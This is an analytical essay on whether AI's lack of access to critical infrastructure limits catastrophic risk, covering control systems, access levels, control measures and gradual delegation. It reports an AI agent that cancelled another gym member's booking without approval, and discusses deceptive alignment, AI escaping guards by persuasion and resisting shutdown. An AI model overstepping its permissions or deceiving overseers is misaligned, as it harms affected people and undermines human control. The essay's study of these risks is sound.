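# Whether AI systems lack access to critical infrastructure, and why access matters for catastrophe

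## The claim that AI lacks access to critical infrastructure, and the terms it uses

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger a society's safety, health or economy, such as power, water, transport, communications and finance. One argument against catastrophic AI risk is that AI cannot do damage on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, partly because it does not control enough of these systems. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, made this argument in a few sentences of *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*. This short essay for general readers came out in July 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

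It replied to a one-sentence public statement from May of that year, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

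Eisikovits took two scenarios as typical of the fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. In one, an AI system whose job is to make as many paper clips as possible destroys factories and causes car accidents to get raw material. In the other, an AI system whose job is to get a table at a popular restaurant shuts down mobile networks and traffic lights so that nobody else can get one.

The paper clip story comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where it concerns a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field. Its programmers mistakenly give it paper clip production as its top goal, and it converts the earth and then growing parts of space into paper clip factories. Nobody has to connect it to a factory first. Bostrom thought that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able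 to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to let it out. Eisikovits instead applied the story to the AI of 2023, which makes it much easier to dismiss.

Eisikovits measures AI's potential for damage against COVID-19, which caused almost 7 million deaths, and the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which caused probably more than 200,000. AI is "nowhere near gaining the ability to do this kind of damage", Eisikovits wrote, because existing applications carry out specific tasks and are far from being able to choose a goal and plan the smaller goals that lead to it, and because AI "does not have autonomous access to sufficient parts of our critical infrastructure". The rest of the essay is about the worry that people who leave everyday judgments to algorithms will slowly lose the ability to make them.

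### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The scenarios need an agent that plans goals and subgoals.
2. Existing AI executes specific tasks and cannot plan in this way.
3. The scenarios also need control of enough critical infrastructure.
4. Existing AI has no autonomous access to that much of it.
5. So existing AI cannot cause damage on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war.

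Premises 1 and 2 form one argument, and premises 3 and 4 form another, independent argument for the same conclusion. An AI could be a brilliant planner but fail because it has no connection to anything beyond its chat window, or it could control every power station in a country but be unable to plan. So if premises 1 and 3 hold, either premise 2 or premise 4 is enough to establish the conclusion. A critic therefore has to rebut both arguments. Evidence that utilities have connected AI to their pumps, for example, would not rebut the argument about planning.

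Premises 2 and 4 are logically independent, but in practice, if premise 2 fails, premise 4 could fail as a result. In Bostrom's scenario, a superintelligence starts with no access and gets it by outwitting its guards. If planning ability can get an AI access, premise 4 can fail without anyone deciding to connect the AI to infrastructure.

Both sides more or less accept Premise 3. In a critical article on the narrative of catastrophic AI, Bareis and Ackerl describe the worried side as focused on power-seeking machines that seize critical infrastructure or humanity as a whole. *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (2023), by another academic and published in The Conversation in the same month as the essay, concludes that AI could in theory kill large numbers of people, but that this depends largely on people deciding to give it executive control.

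Premise 1 is less secure. It holds for the two scenarios, since using the traffic lights to get a table takes a plan. But the conclusion covers damage by any route, and some routes may need no plan, only access and a malfunction. Writers in the magazine Noema who consider the fear of a rogue superintelligence a harmful distraction still accept that AI could accidentally kill many people, possibly millions, such as through its use in autonomous nuclear strike technology.

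Premises 2 and 4 also describe AI at a particular date. The signatories of the extinction statement were worried about "advanced, future AI systems", in the words of the Center for AI Safety, so they and Eisikovits could both be right about different years. The phrase "nowhere near" puts them at odds because it is a loose forecast that the gap is wide. Others expected the gap to narrow fast, at least on access. In *Trusted and Trustworthy AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted that people would begin connecting language models to sensors and actuators, which turn signals into physical movement, in 2024, starting with small jobs such as summarising emails.

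Three years after the essay, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) still included both conditions. It lists long-term autonomous planning and access to real-world systems among the things AI would have to get much better at before the worst fears could come true, along with evading oversight and resisting shutdown. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

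A real incident resembles the restaurant scenario on a small scale. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man named Andrew who had asked an AI agent to book his gym classes. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.) According to *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked if the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system didn't check for authorisation before cancelling other people's reservations. It tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, then reported that this had worked and that Andrew was now third. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, pointed out in a public notice that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent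 could not reverse it.

This is some evidence against premise 2, at least as a description of AI in 2026, because the agent chose a means that nobody had suggested to it. It barely weakens premise 4, because a gym's waiting list is not critical infrastructure.

### How a control system works

AI would need access to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical things such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. For example, OT runs a small pumping station that lifts water into a tank on a hill, from which the water flows down to ten thousand homes.

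A sensor in the tank measures the depth of the water and sends the reading to a controller, a small, rugged computer near the pump. All day, the controller repeats a short program that switches the pump on if the depth is below two metres and off if it is above four. An operator, perhaps in a control room miles away, sees the depth, the pressure and the state of the pump on a screen, and can use it to change the two thresholds or to start and stop the pump manually.

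The station also has an interlock, a protective device or fixed rule that blocks a dangerous physical state whatever the control software orders. This one is a pressure switch on the pump's power supply. If someone closes a valve downstream while the pump is running, the pressure rises, the switch cuts the power, and no command from the controller or the screen can keep the motor turning. Engineers can also write an interlock in code, but anyone able to rewrite that code can remove the protection.

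The last network is the office network, where staff handle billing, email and maintenance schedules. The station sends copies of its readings to the office so that planners can forecast demand. This connection can be one-way, so that no commands can travel back to the station. But a utility that wants its technicians to log in from home has to open a path into the station, and an attacker, or an AI system with the right password, could use the same path.

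CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, number these layers in guidance they wrote with partners in several other countries. Sensors and other field devices are level 0, controllers level 1, operators' screens level 2, site-wide systems level 3, and business networks levels 4 and 5. The agencies place most predictive machine learning, such as a model that spots a failing pump from its sensor data, at levels 0 to 3. They place large language models usually at levels 4 and 5, where the models may work on exported data. In this scheme, the AI most able to plan is furthest from the physical equipment, and the AI closest to it is mostly narrow, meaning that engineers built it for one kind of task and it has no general planning ability.

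The word "autonomous" can also describe ordinary automation. The controller at the station already works without anyone's approval, but it does only what an engineer wrote down, and nobody considers it a threat to civilisation. A machine-learning model gets its rule from data, so its response to unusual conditions is harder to predict, and an agent chooses its own steps. Eisikovits's claim would be plainly false if it were about automation in general, so it has to be about machine-learning models or agents.

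### Levels of access and ways of getting it

Access means the connections, credentials and permissions that let a system affect something outside itself. Suppose a water utility buys an AI system to save money by pumping at night, when electricity is cheap. The utility could give the system any of four levels of access.

| Level of access | What the AI system does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
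| Advice only | Reads exported data and recommends new thresholds for the pump | Decides, and enters any change by hand |
| Action after approval | Prepares the change and sends it to the controller once a person agrees | Approves each change before it takes effect |
| Action under supervision | Changes the thresholds itself | Watches, and can interrupt or reverse a change |
| Action without supervision | Changes the thresholds itself | Sets limits in advance and does not watch routine operation |

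Premise 4 concerns autonomous access, which begins at action under supervision, because from that level on the system acts without a person approving each step. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) classifies AI in infrastructure in nearly the same way. Its human-in-the-loop category corresponds to action after approval, human-on-the-loop to action under supervision, and full automation to action without supervision. It has no separate category for advice, and it adds one called human-in-command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the rules for escalation. The paper places the crucial line between approval and supervision. A system under supervision keeps acting if the operator leaves the room, whereas one that needs approval waits.

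Granted access is access that someone gave the system on purpose. For example, the utility grants access when it creates an account that lets the night-pumping software write new thresholds.

An AI system inherits access when it comes with software or credentials that people connected for some other reason, without anyone at the utility deciding to grant the AI access. For example, an engineer might install an AI assistant to sort email and run it under a personal account that can also open a remote session to the pumping station. The assistant can then open that session too. A supplier might also replace a worn-out controller with a newer model that contains AI. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate report that some operational technology (OT) devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to function.

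Taken access is access without permission, through a stolen password, a software flaw, or a technician whom the AI system has persuaded to open a connection. The gym agent had taken access in this sense. The booking system left the cancellation function unguarded, but the gym had not given customers permission to cancel one another's places.

The gym case also separates three things that are easy to confuse: what an AI system can do, what people permit it to do, and what it can reach. The agent could write a cancellation request and reach the function that accepted it, but it had no permission to do so. The email assistant may have permission only to read messages and still be able to reach a pump. Premise 4 is about reach. A company rule against AI control of equipment is evidence about permission, so it supports premise 4 only to the extent that the network enforces the rule.

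### How much access is "sufficient"

Things can go wrong at the pumping station on very different scales. If the tank overflows or the pump burns out, some homes go without water for a day or two, which is a local accident. If the same fault cuts off water or power across a whole region for weeks, it is a severe disaster. People die, perhaps thousands of them, but other regions can send help and the society recovers. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a major pandemic or a nuclear war. Eisikovits's claim is only about catastrophe, so an AI system that cut off a city's water would not refute it.

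The catastrophes used for comparison also vary widely in scale. Eisikovits's death toll for COVID-19 is about 35 times his toll for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the extinction that the signatories warned of would kill far more people than either.

The word "sufficient" leaves the threshold open. The essay has no figure for how much infrastructure would be enough and no indication of which parts would count. Critical infrastructure is a broad category. The European Union's 2022 directive, as Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, covers 11 sectors, from energy and drinking water to banking, space and food. Counting connected sites may also be the wrong measure. Sharma and Pursiainen note that electricity and communications often act as hubs from which a failure spreads. Access to a few grid control rooms could therefore matter more than access to every water pump in the country.

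Researchers writing in Scientific American set a much higher standard, though specifically for extinction. They concluded that an AI system would need four capabilities to cause it. The system would have to control key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for making chemicals, persuade people to help it, hide its actions for long enough, and keep operating without human support after society began to collapse. Control of all the pumps together would not meet that standard.

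Unless premise 4 specifies how much access would make it false, a defender can accept every new report of AI in a control room and reply that the access is still not enough, while a critic can treat the first report as a refutation.

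## The case that missing access limits the damage AI can do

Eisikovits's premise about access describes the AI of 2023 and is no reason to expect access to stay limited as AI improves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offered several reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

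Their case does not need Eisikovits's other premise, that AI cannot plan. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, some of whom then warmed to the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they replied that these readers had perhaps misunderstood it, because a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it either. Evidence that AI was quickly gaining control of important things would therefore count directly against their case, but a new model's brilliant results on reasoning tests would not.

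### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge, tools and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that intelligence is the wrong basis for judging what a technology could do to the world.

A more capable system can have less power to act than a simpler one. A language model in a chat window might work out a better pumping schedule than any engineer, but unlike the station's simple controller, it can't switch on the pump.

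On this view, the fear of losing control of AI assumes that AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that this growing power ends in people losing control. People who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping capable systems from gaining power. They focus on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend, so that even a very powerful system would not turn against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment as the main defence, and want to keep capable systems from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe.

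In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) summarizes the pessimistic view before looking for weaknesses in the larger argument it belongs to. On this view, superhuman AI would gradually accumulate power and resources because its far greater intelligence would make them easier for it to get than for people.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. A utility's login rules and a regulator's licensing requirements are examples. An AI system that becomes much more capable by rewriting its own code does not gain a password or a licence by doing so. For this reason, they doubt that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would produce superintelligence. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

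I think this is the point on which most of the disagreement turns, and it is only partly about AI.

A password keeps an AI system out only if the system cannot guess it, steal it or persuade someone to reveal it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they give little weight to tests that seem to show that AI is dangerously persuasive. In one set of tests, some participants had nothing at stake, and others stood to lose only a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

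The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, objects in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that there is no reason for persuasive ability to peak at the human level. Someone who had only met the people of one village would not have predicted that anyone could be as persuasive as Ronald Reagan. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that AI will become more persuasive than humans. Tests with £20 at stake can't settle the question either way.

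AI auditors use the term "affordances" for what lets an AI system use its capabilities. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* defines affordances as the resources and opportunities in the system's environment. Internet access, a command line and a staff member's credentials are examples. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), argue that the depth of an audit should be proportional to a system's affordances as well as its capabilities.

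Suppose a water utility uses the same language model in two places. In the office, it summarises maintenance logs. In the control room, it has a command line on the network that reaches the pumps. An audit of the model alone would give the same result for both, though only the control-room installation could cut off anyone's water. A clean audit can also go out of date without any change to the model, because an engineer can add a tool in an afternoon. And a model may be able to do things it isn't permitted to do, as with the gym's unguarded cancellation function.

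### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast partly on the record of AI in high-stakes work. They listed about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most use decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables, and none use the methods behind modern language models.

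Narayanan and Kapoor think that errors that are hard to find in complex models make organisations cautious. Their main example is a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Regulation, such as the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices in the United States, adds further delay.

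Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for a similar reason. Developers needed data from real roads to improve the cars, but they could only expand road tests as fast as safety allowed. When a job needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the overall system.

AI Futures Project thinks this evidence is out of date and looks at the wrong adopters. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to pay for it, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can just open the chatbot. It therefore expects the boldest adopters to determine how quickly AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

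Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such figures. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of them asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The figures of 76% and 12% are so far apart that the surveys presumably counted different things. Even the higher figure is weaker evidence of access than it seems, because a doctor who asks AI for a second opinion only lets it give advice. The study shows that AI advice can spread through a profession without any institution approving it, which weakens the claim that institutions hold AI back, but it isn't evidence that hospitals let AI adjust a patient's drip. AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially when they require robots or refitted factories. Its scenario depends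 mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

### The proving ground

Slow adoption only delays the danger, since AI could still end up in charge of a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations give a system access to consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work, so a system that takes orders too literally or lacks common sense would fail long before anyone gave it control of a factory.

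They illustrate this with a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paper clips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it. It would never graduate to running the paper clip industry. They see the same filter at work in the car industry, where Waymo, with a strong safety culture, came to lead the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. (They expect market forces to do much of this filtering.)

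The gym agent incident supports the argument, because the agent misbehaved where little was at stake and the story reached the national news. But such a warning helps only if somebody acts on it and if an AI system's good behaviour on low-stakes tasks predicts how it will behave when the stakes are high.

There are innocent reasons why it might not. The sepsis tool passed its early tests but failed in practice. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Night-pumping software could likewise run perfectly for three years and then face its first regional blackout during a drought, and the utility would have no way to tell from its record how it would respond.

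Deceptive alignment is a worse problem. A deceptively aligned system appears to be aligned while people are testing it, or while it has little power, and behaves harmfully once it has enough power. A good record is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that an untrustworthy system would have been less likely to produce it. If an honest system would behave well on 99.9% of days during its trial, and a deceptive one would do the same to pass, then a thousand good days don't change the odds that the system is honest.

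Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to work on both before and after release. Testing for deception is already a standard part of safety evaluations. Better AI also makes deception easier to detect, and testers can examine the inside of an AI system, which they can't do with a human liar. If a deceptive system goes undetected, it still faces the defences around whatever it tries to attack.

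This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. Confidence in the system now depends on the detectors and the outer defences, and much less on the record of good behaviour in minor jobs. The essay doesn't establish how good the detectors are, which is an empirical question.

AI Futures Project doubts that the outer defences would hold against a much more capable opponent. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which no defence can stop, and everyone else, for whom a good password is enough. Organisations that face foreign intelligence services also worry about their employees' loyalty, which is the human equivalent of alignment. AI Futures Project would rather avoid having such an enemy in the first place.

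The two sides partly agree about control. AI Futures Project considers it valuable while AI is close to human level, and accepts that it might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and did not act as an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but they think AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. Someone who rejects that forecast has much less reason to share their confidence about control.

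The proving-ground argument also applies only to access that someone deliberately grants. An email assistant running on an engineer's account inherits that account's connection to the pumping station, even though no one has tested the assistant for work there.

### Controls between full trust and constant approval

Public discussion of AI control tends to focus on two approaches that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as opposite extremes. One is to align the model and leave safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve every action, which loses much of the benefit of automation. They expect that the person will end up approving actions without properly checking them, or that an organisation requiring such approval will lose out to a less careful one.

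Between these extremes they list a large number of other controls, most of them borrowed from older branches of engineering and computing. At the pumping station, with its new night-pumping software, some of them might look like this:

| Control | What it does | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives a program only the access its task requires | The software can change two thresholds and nothing else |
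| Fail-safe | Puts equipment into a safe state after a malfunction | If the software crashes, the controller returns to its old thresholds |
| Circuit breaker | Stops an operation when a measurement crosses a preset limit | If the tank falls below one metre, the station locks the software out |
| Reversible actions | Let people undo a change | An operator can restore yesterday's thresholds with one command |
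| Auditing | Checks a system before use and at intervals afterwards | Engineers run the software on last year's demand before connecting it |
| Monitoring | Alerts people when behaviour departs from what they expect | An alarm sounds if the pump runs at an unusual hour |
| Escalation | Passes risky or uncertain decisions to a person | The software asks an operator before acting during a drought |

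They also mention duplicate components, mathematical proofs that critical code meets its specification, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable but less reliable ones.

Most of these controls work whatever the AI is trying to do, so control could succeed without alignment. The software can't open a valve that its account has no permission to control, whether it is trying to cause a flood or has made an arithmetic error. Escalation is the exception in the table, because it may depend on the software detecting and reporting its own uncertainty.

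The gym's booking system lacked at least two of these protections, least privilege and reversible actions. A simple authorisation check would have stopped the agent without any change to the agent itself. The case therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people should put defences around the things they want to protect. But these protections are controls that people could install, and many systems do not have them.

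Narayanan and Kapoor openly present their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, and in the follow-up they write that many limits on AI's power are "(and should be)" external. But the claim that AI's power should be limited doesn't support the prediction that it will be. If access stays limited only where people work to limit it, then those limits have to be maintained, and the argument doesn't show that a utility is safe if it neglects them.

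People do add controls, though sometimes late. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers. Markets had survived the crash, so there was time to learn from it. If the first failure were a catastrophe, there might be no such chance.

One of their examples also shows where the list could fall short. They accept that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device might misbehave and cause a catastrophic loss of data. They treat this mainly as a problem of concentrated power and favour decentralisation as the answer. But each owner could have tested the agent carefully on one device and seen nothing wrong. The danger is a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a fault. Controls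 applied to each device separately may miss it.

### The need for robots and electricity

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, approaches the question from the physical side. His paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the Journal of Cyber Policy, disputes the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks, threatens humanity's existence. The Internet Governance Project, which Mueller directs, summarised an early version in *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), including its criticism of the concept of general intelligence in machines and of the habit of seeing machines as human.

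According to Georgia Tech's account of the paper, Mueller argues that a misaligned AI could not grow beyond human control through computation alone. It would also need robots or some other physical means of acting, a power source, and the infrastructure to maintain itself. A data centre has none of these unless people provide them. Mueller adds that physics limits how large a machine can be and how much it can compute, and that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong.

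The argument is strongest against scenarios in which AI replaces humanity. A system that killed everyone would soon need power lines repaired and new chips made, which only people can do at present. The researchers writing in Scientific American included the ability to keep running without people among their four conditions for extinction.

The argument is much weaker against a catastrophe that leaves most people alive. An AI system would not need a robot to cut off a city's electricity, because software already operates the circuit breakers. It would not need to outlast the damage either. Self-preservation would deter only a system that predicted the consequences and tried to avoid them, and a malfunctioning one might do neither. Physics limits what a machine can do, but a machine could do enormous harm without coming near those limits.

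Reprogramming also works only if somebody notices the fault in time and can still access the machine. Mueller's example is an AI player in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of trying to win. Its designers could take their time fixing that, but there might be less time to fix an error in a system that controls the electricity supply.

### Checkpoints on the way to catastrophe

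A more general argument for relying on missing access is that AI would have to pass a series of checkpoints before it could destroy humanity, and people could stop it at any of them. The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this argument from articles and interviews. They list five checkpoints:

1. People decide whether to build a superintelligent AI.
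2. They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
3. They decide whether to develop a fully automated economy.
4. They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

People can prevent an AI catastrophe if each step leading to it gives them a chance to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker focused on the first step when he wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer was not to build one. Writers in Noema focused on later steps, arguing that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and could do physical harm only with access to the right infrastructure. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious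 use.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are nearly worthless. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would outdo people at planning and persuasion too. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, and find software flaws unknown to anyone else. It could hack into a weapons facility without waiting to be given access, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

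They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. Recognising the danger looks hard, because AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and developers understand little of how the models work inside. Agreement looks no easier, since no leading AI company joined in when an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models.

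Their criticism of the later checkpoints follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, since a system that is better than people at everything is also better at getting around restrictions on its access. This argument has little bearing on AI that is very capable but well short of superintelligence, and the later checkpoints might still work against such AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of AI in mind, because they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

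One of the objections applies even without a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues point out that a system embedded in power grids, financial networks and communications would be hard to shut down, because doing so could cause widespread disruption. They imagine a superintelligence embedding itself deliberately, but a utility could produce the same result with ordinary software over ten years by retiring the staff and equipment that used to do the job. The utility could still switch the software off, but doing so would cause a blackout.

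Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not cover controls on access to weapons of mass destruction. They exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need deeper study, though they agree that it is an area of concern. When they discuss accidents, they compare AI to nuclear power, which produced no arms race and met a strong public backlash because its dangers were local. They acknowledge that nuclear weapons did produce an arms race.

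Leaving out the armed forces is a large exclusion from an argument about catastrophe. AI Futures Project names them among the three adopters that matter most, and notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. It isn't clear from the contracts alone what the AI can access. But slow hospital procurement and cautious car regulation don't help predict what an army at war would decide, and armies control nuclear weapons, the kind used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Eisikovits cites as a comparison.

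## The case that people will hand over control step by step

Limits on AI's access to infrastructure last only as long as people maintain them, and several writers on AI risk think people will have good reasons to stop. In their accounts, people give AI access a little at a time because each increase saves them money or trouble, so AI doesn't need to break into anything. This is delegation, which means moving a decision from a person to an automated system. It can happen formally, when someone changes what the system has permission to do, or in practice, when people stop checking what it proposes.

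### Why tools become agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent. A tool works out which action would score best on some measure and shows the result to a person, while an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it finds a good route but doesn't drive the car. AI of this kind would stay at the advice-only level of access.

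Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised) that this arrangement would not last, because people who used agents would outcompete people who used tools. The economic part of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step of a process takes a share *s* of the total time, then speeding up every other step without limit makes the whole process at most 1/*s* times as fast. If a person accounts for half the time a trading firm needs to make a decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed. Gwern thinks this is why high-frequency trading firms keep so few people in the process, and why staff at one such firm, Knight Capital, found it hard to step in before the losses mounted when something went wrong.

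The person's share of the time also grows as the software gets faster. Suppose software takes nine minutes to plan a change to a pumping schedule and an operator takes one minute to approve it. The operator accounts for a tenth of the time, so the utility would gain little by removing the approval. If new software plans the change in five seconds, the operator accounts for 92% of the time, and removing the approval would make the process 13 times as fast.

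How much that speed matters depends on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor think human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, and a tank that takes hours to fill doesn't need a decision in five seconds. Speed is more likely to matter in a power grid, where supply has to match demand from moment to moment.

People can also hand over control because a system is more accurate than they are. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level were leaving most of the play to the program and picking from its suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won because of human errors on the other side, including misplaced mouse clicks. People now mostly prepare the program's openings. But chess is close to the easiest case for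 telling whether people still add anything, because every game soon produces a clear result, whereas a utility might wait years to find out whether its operators do.

A tool can also have large effects without any access. Google Maps and Waze don't control traffic lights, but so many drivers follow their directions that people in many places, especially Los Angeles, accuse the apps of making traffic worse. If people routinely follow a system's advice, the system in effect makes the decisions, even though its formal role is only to advise.

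Gwern's prediction has held up well for AI in general. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies now build agents deliberately, because it makes business sense and their users want them. Power station operators may want something different. Gwern accepts that regulation and fears of rare disasters or of many systems failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

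### Six stages at a water utility

Suppose the utility with the hilltop tank buys AI software that recommends changes to its pumping schedule. This invented example shows how one organisation could hand over control step by step.

In the first summer, the software makes 20 recommendations in a shift, and an operator checks each one. Nearly all are good, and the electricity bill falls.

The volume then grows. The utility extends the software to its other pumping stations, and then to valves and water pressure. One operator with a 480-minute shift had 24 minutes for each of 20 recommendations, but has only 48 seconds for each of 600. If a proper check takes six minutes, the operator can do 80 in a shift:

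| Recommendations per shift | Time available for each | Share the operator can check properly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 minutes | All |
| 80 | 6 minutes | All |
| 200 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 40% |
| 600 | 48 seconds | 13% |

Checking all 600 would take seven and a half operators, whose wages could easily cost more than the software saves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts the same problem across the economy, because AI's work will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely.

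Approval becomes routine because checking rarely finds anything harmful. Suppose one recommendation in 6,000 is harmful, which at 600 a day means one every ten days. An operator who properly checks a random 80 each day and approves the rest unchecked will find a harmful one only about once every 75 days. Gwern expects users to check a tool's answers less the more they trust it, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly. More accurate software makes this worse, because the operator finds even fewer harmful recommendations per hour of checking. The software then makes most of the decisions in practice, even though it still formally needs approval to act.

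Next, the utility automates the exceptions. At first the software refers odd cases, such as a burst main or a nonsensical sensor reading, to an operator. These cases often come up at three in the morning, and the operator usually picks the software's top option. So a manager lets the software handle the most common kind of exception by itself, and a few months later the next most common. But AI is least reliable on exceptions. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that AI designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent struggles with cascading failures and crises beyond its training assumptions, so they recommend strict bounds on its autonomy.

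The utility then loses staff and manual skills. Operators retire and the utility doesn't replace them, or it replaces them with people who have never run the station by hand. This can start well before the software is good enough to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call it anticipatory disinvestment, in which companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, and the resulting shortage makes AI more necessary.

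Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, gives an example from before the current wave of AI. Many American government systems still need COBOL, an old programming language that introductory courses rarely teach because people have considered it obsolete for decades. When 24 million workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. Nobody had chosen to make those systems unmaintainable. Price also cites Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Ten years later the advice looks premature, and hospitals that followed it would have been short of radiologists whether or not the AI was ready.

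Finally, reversal becomes hard. The utility would have to hire and train operators for work that hardly anyone does any more, while continuing to supply water. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), like Swoboda and colleagues, warn in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI embedded in power grids would be hard to switch off. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a far larger version of this problem, in which people delegate their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". They would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back.

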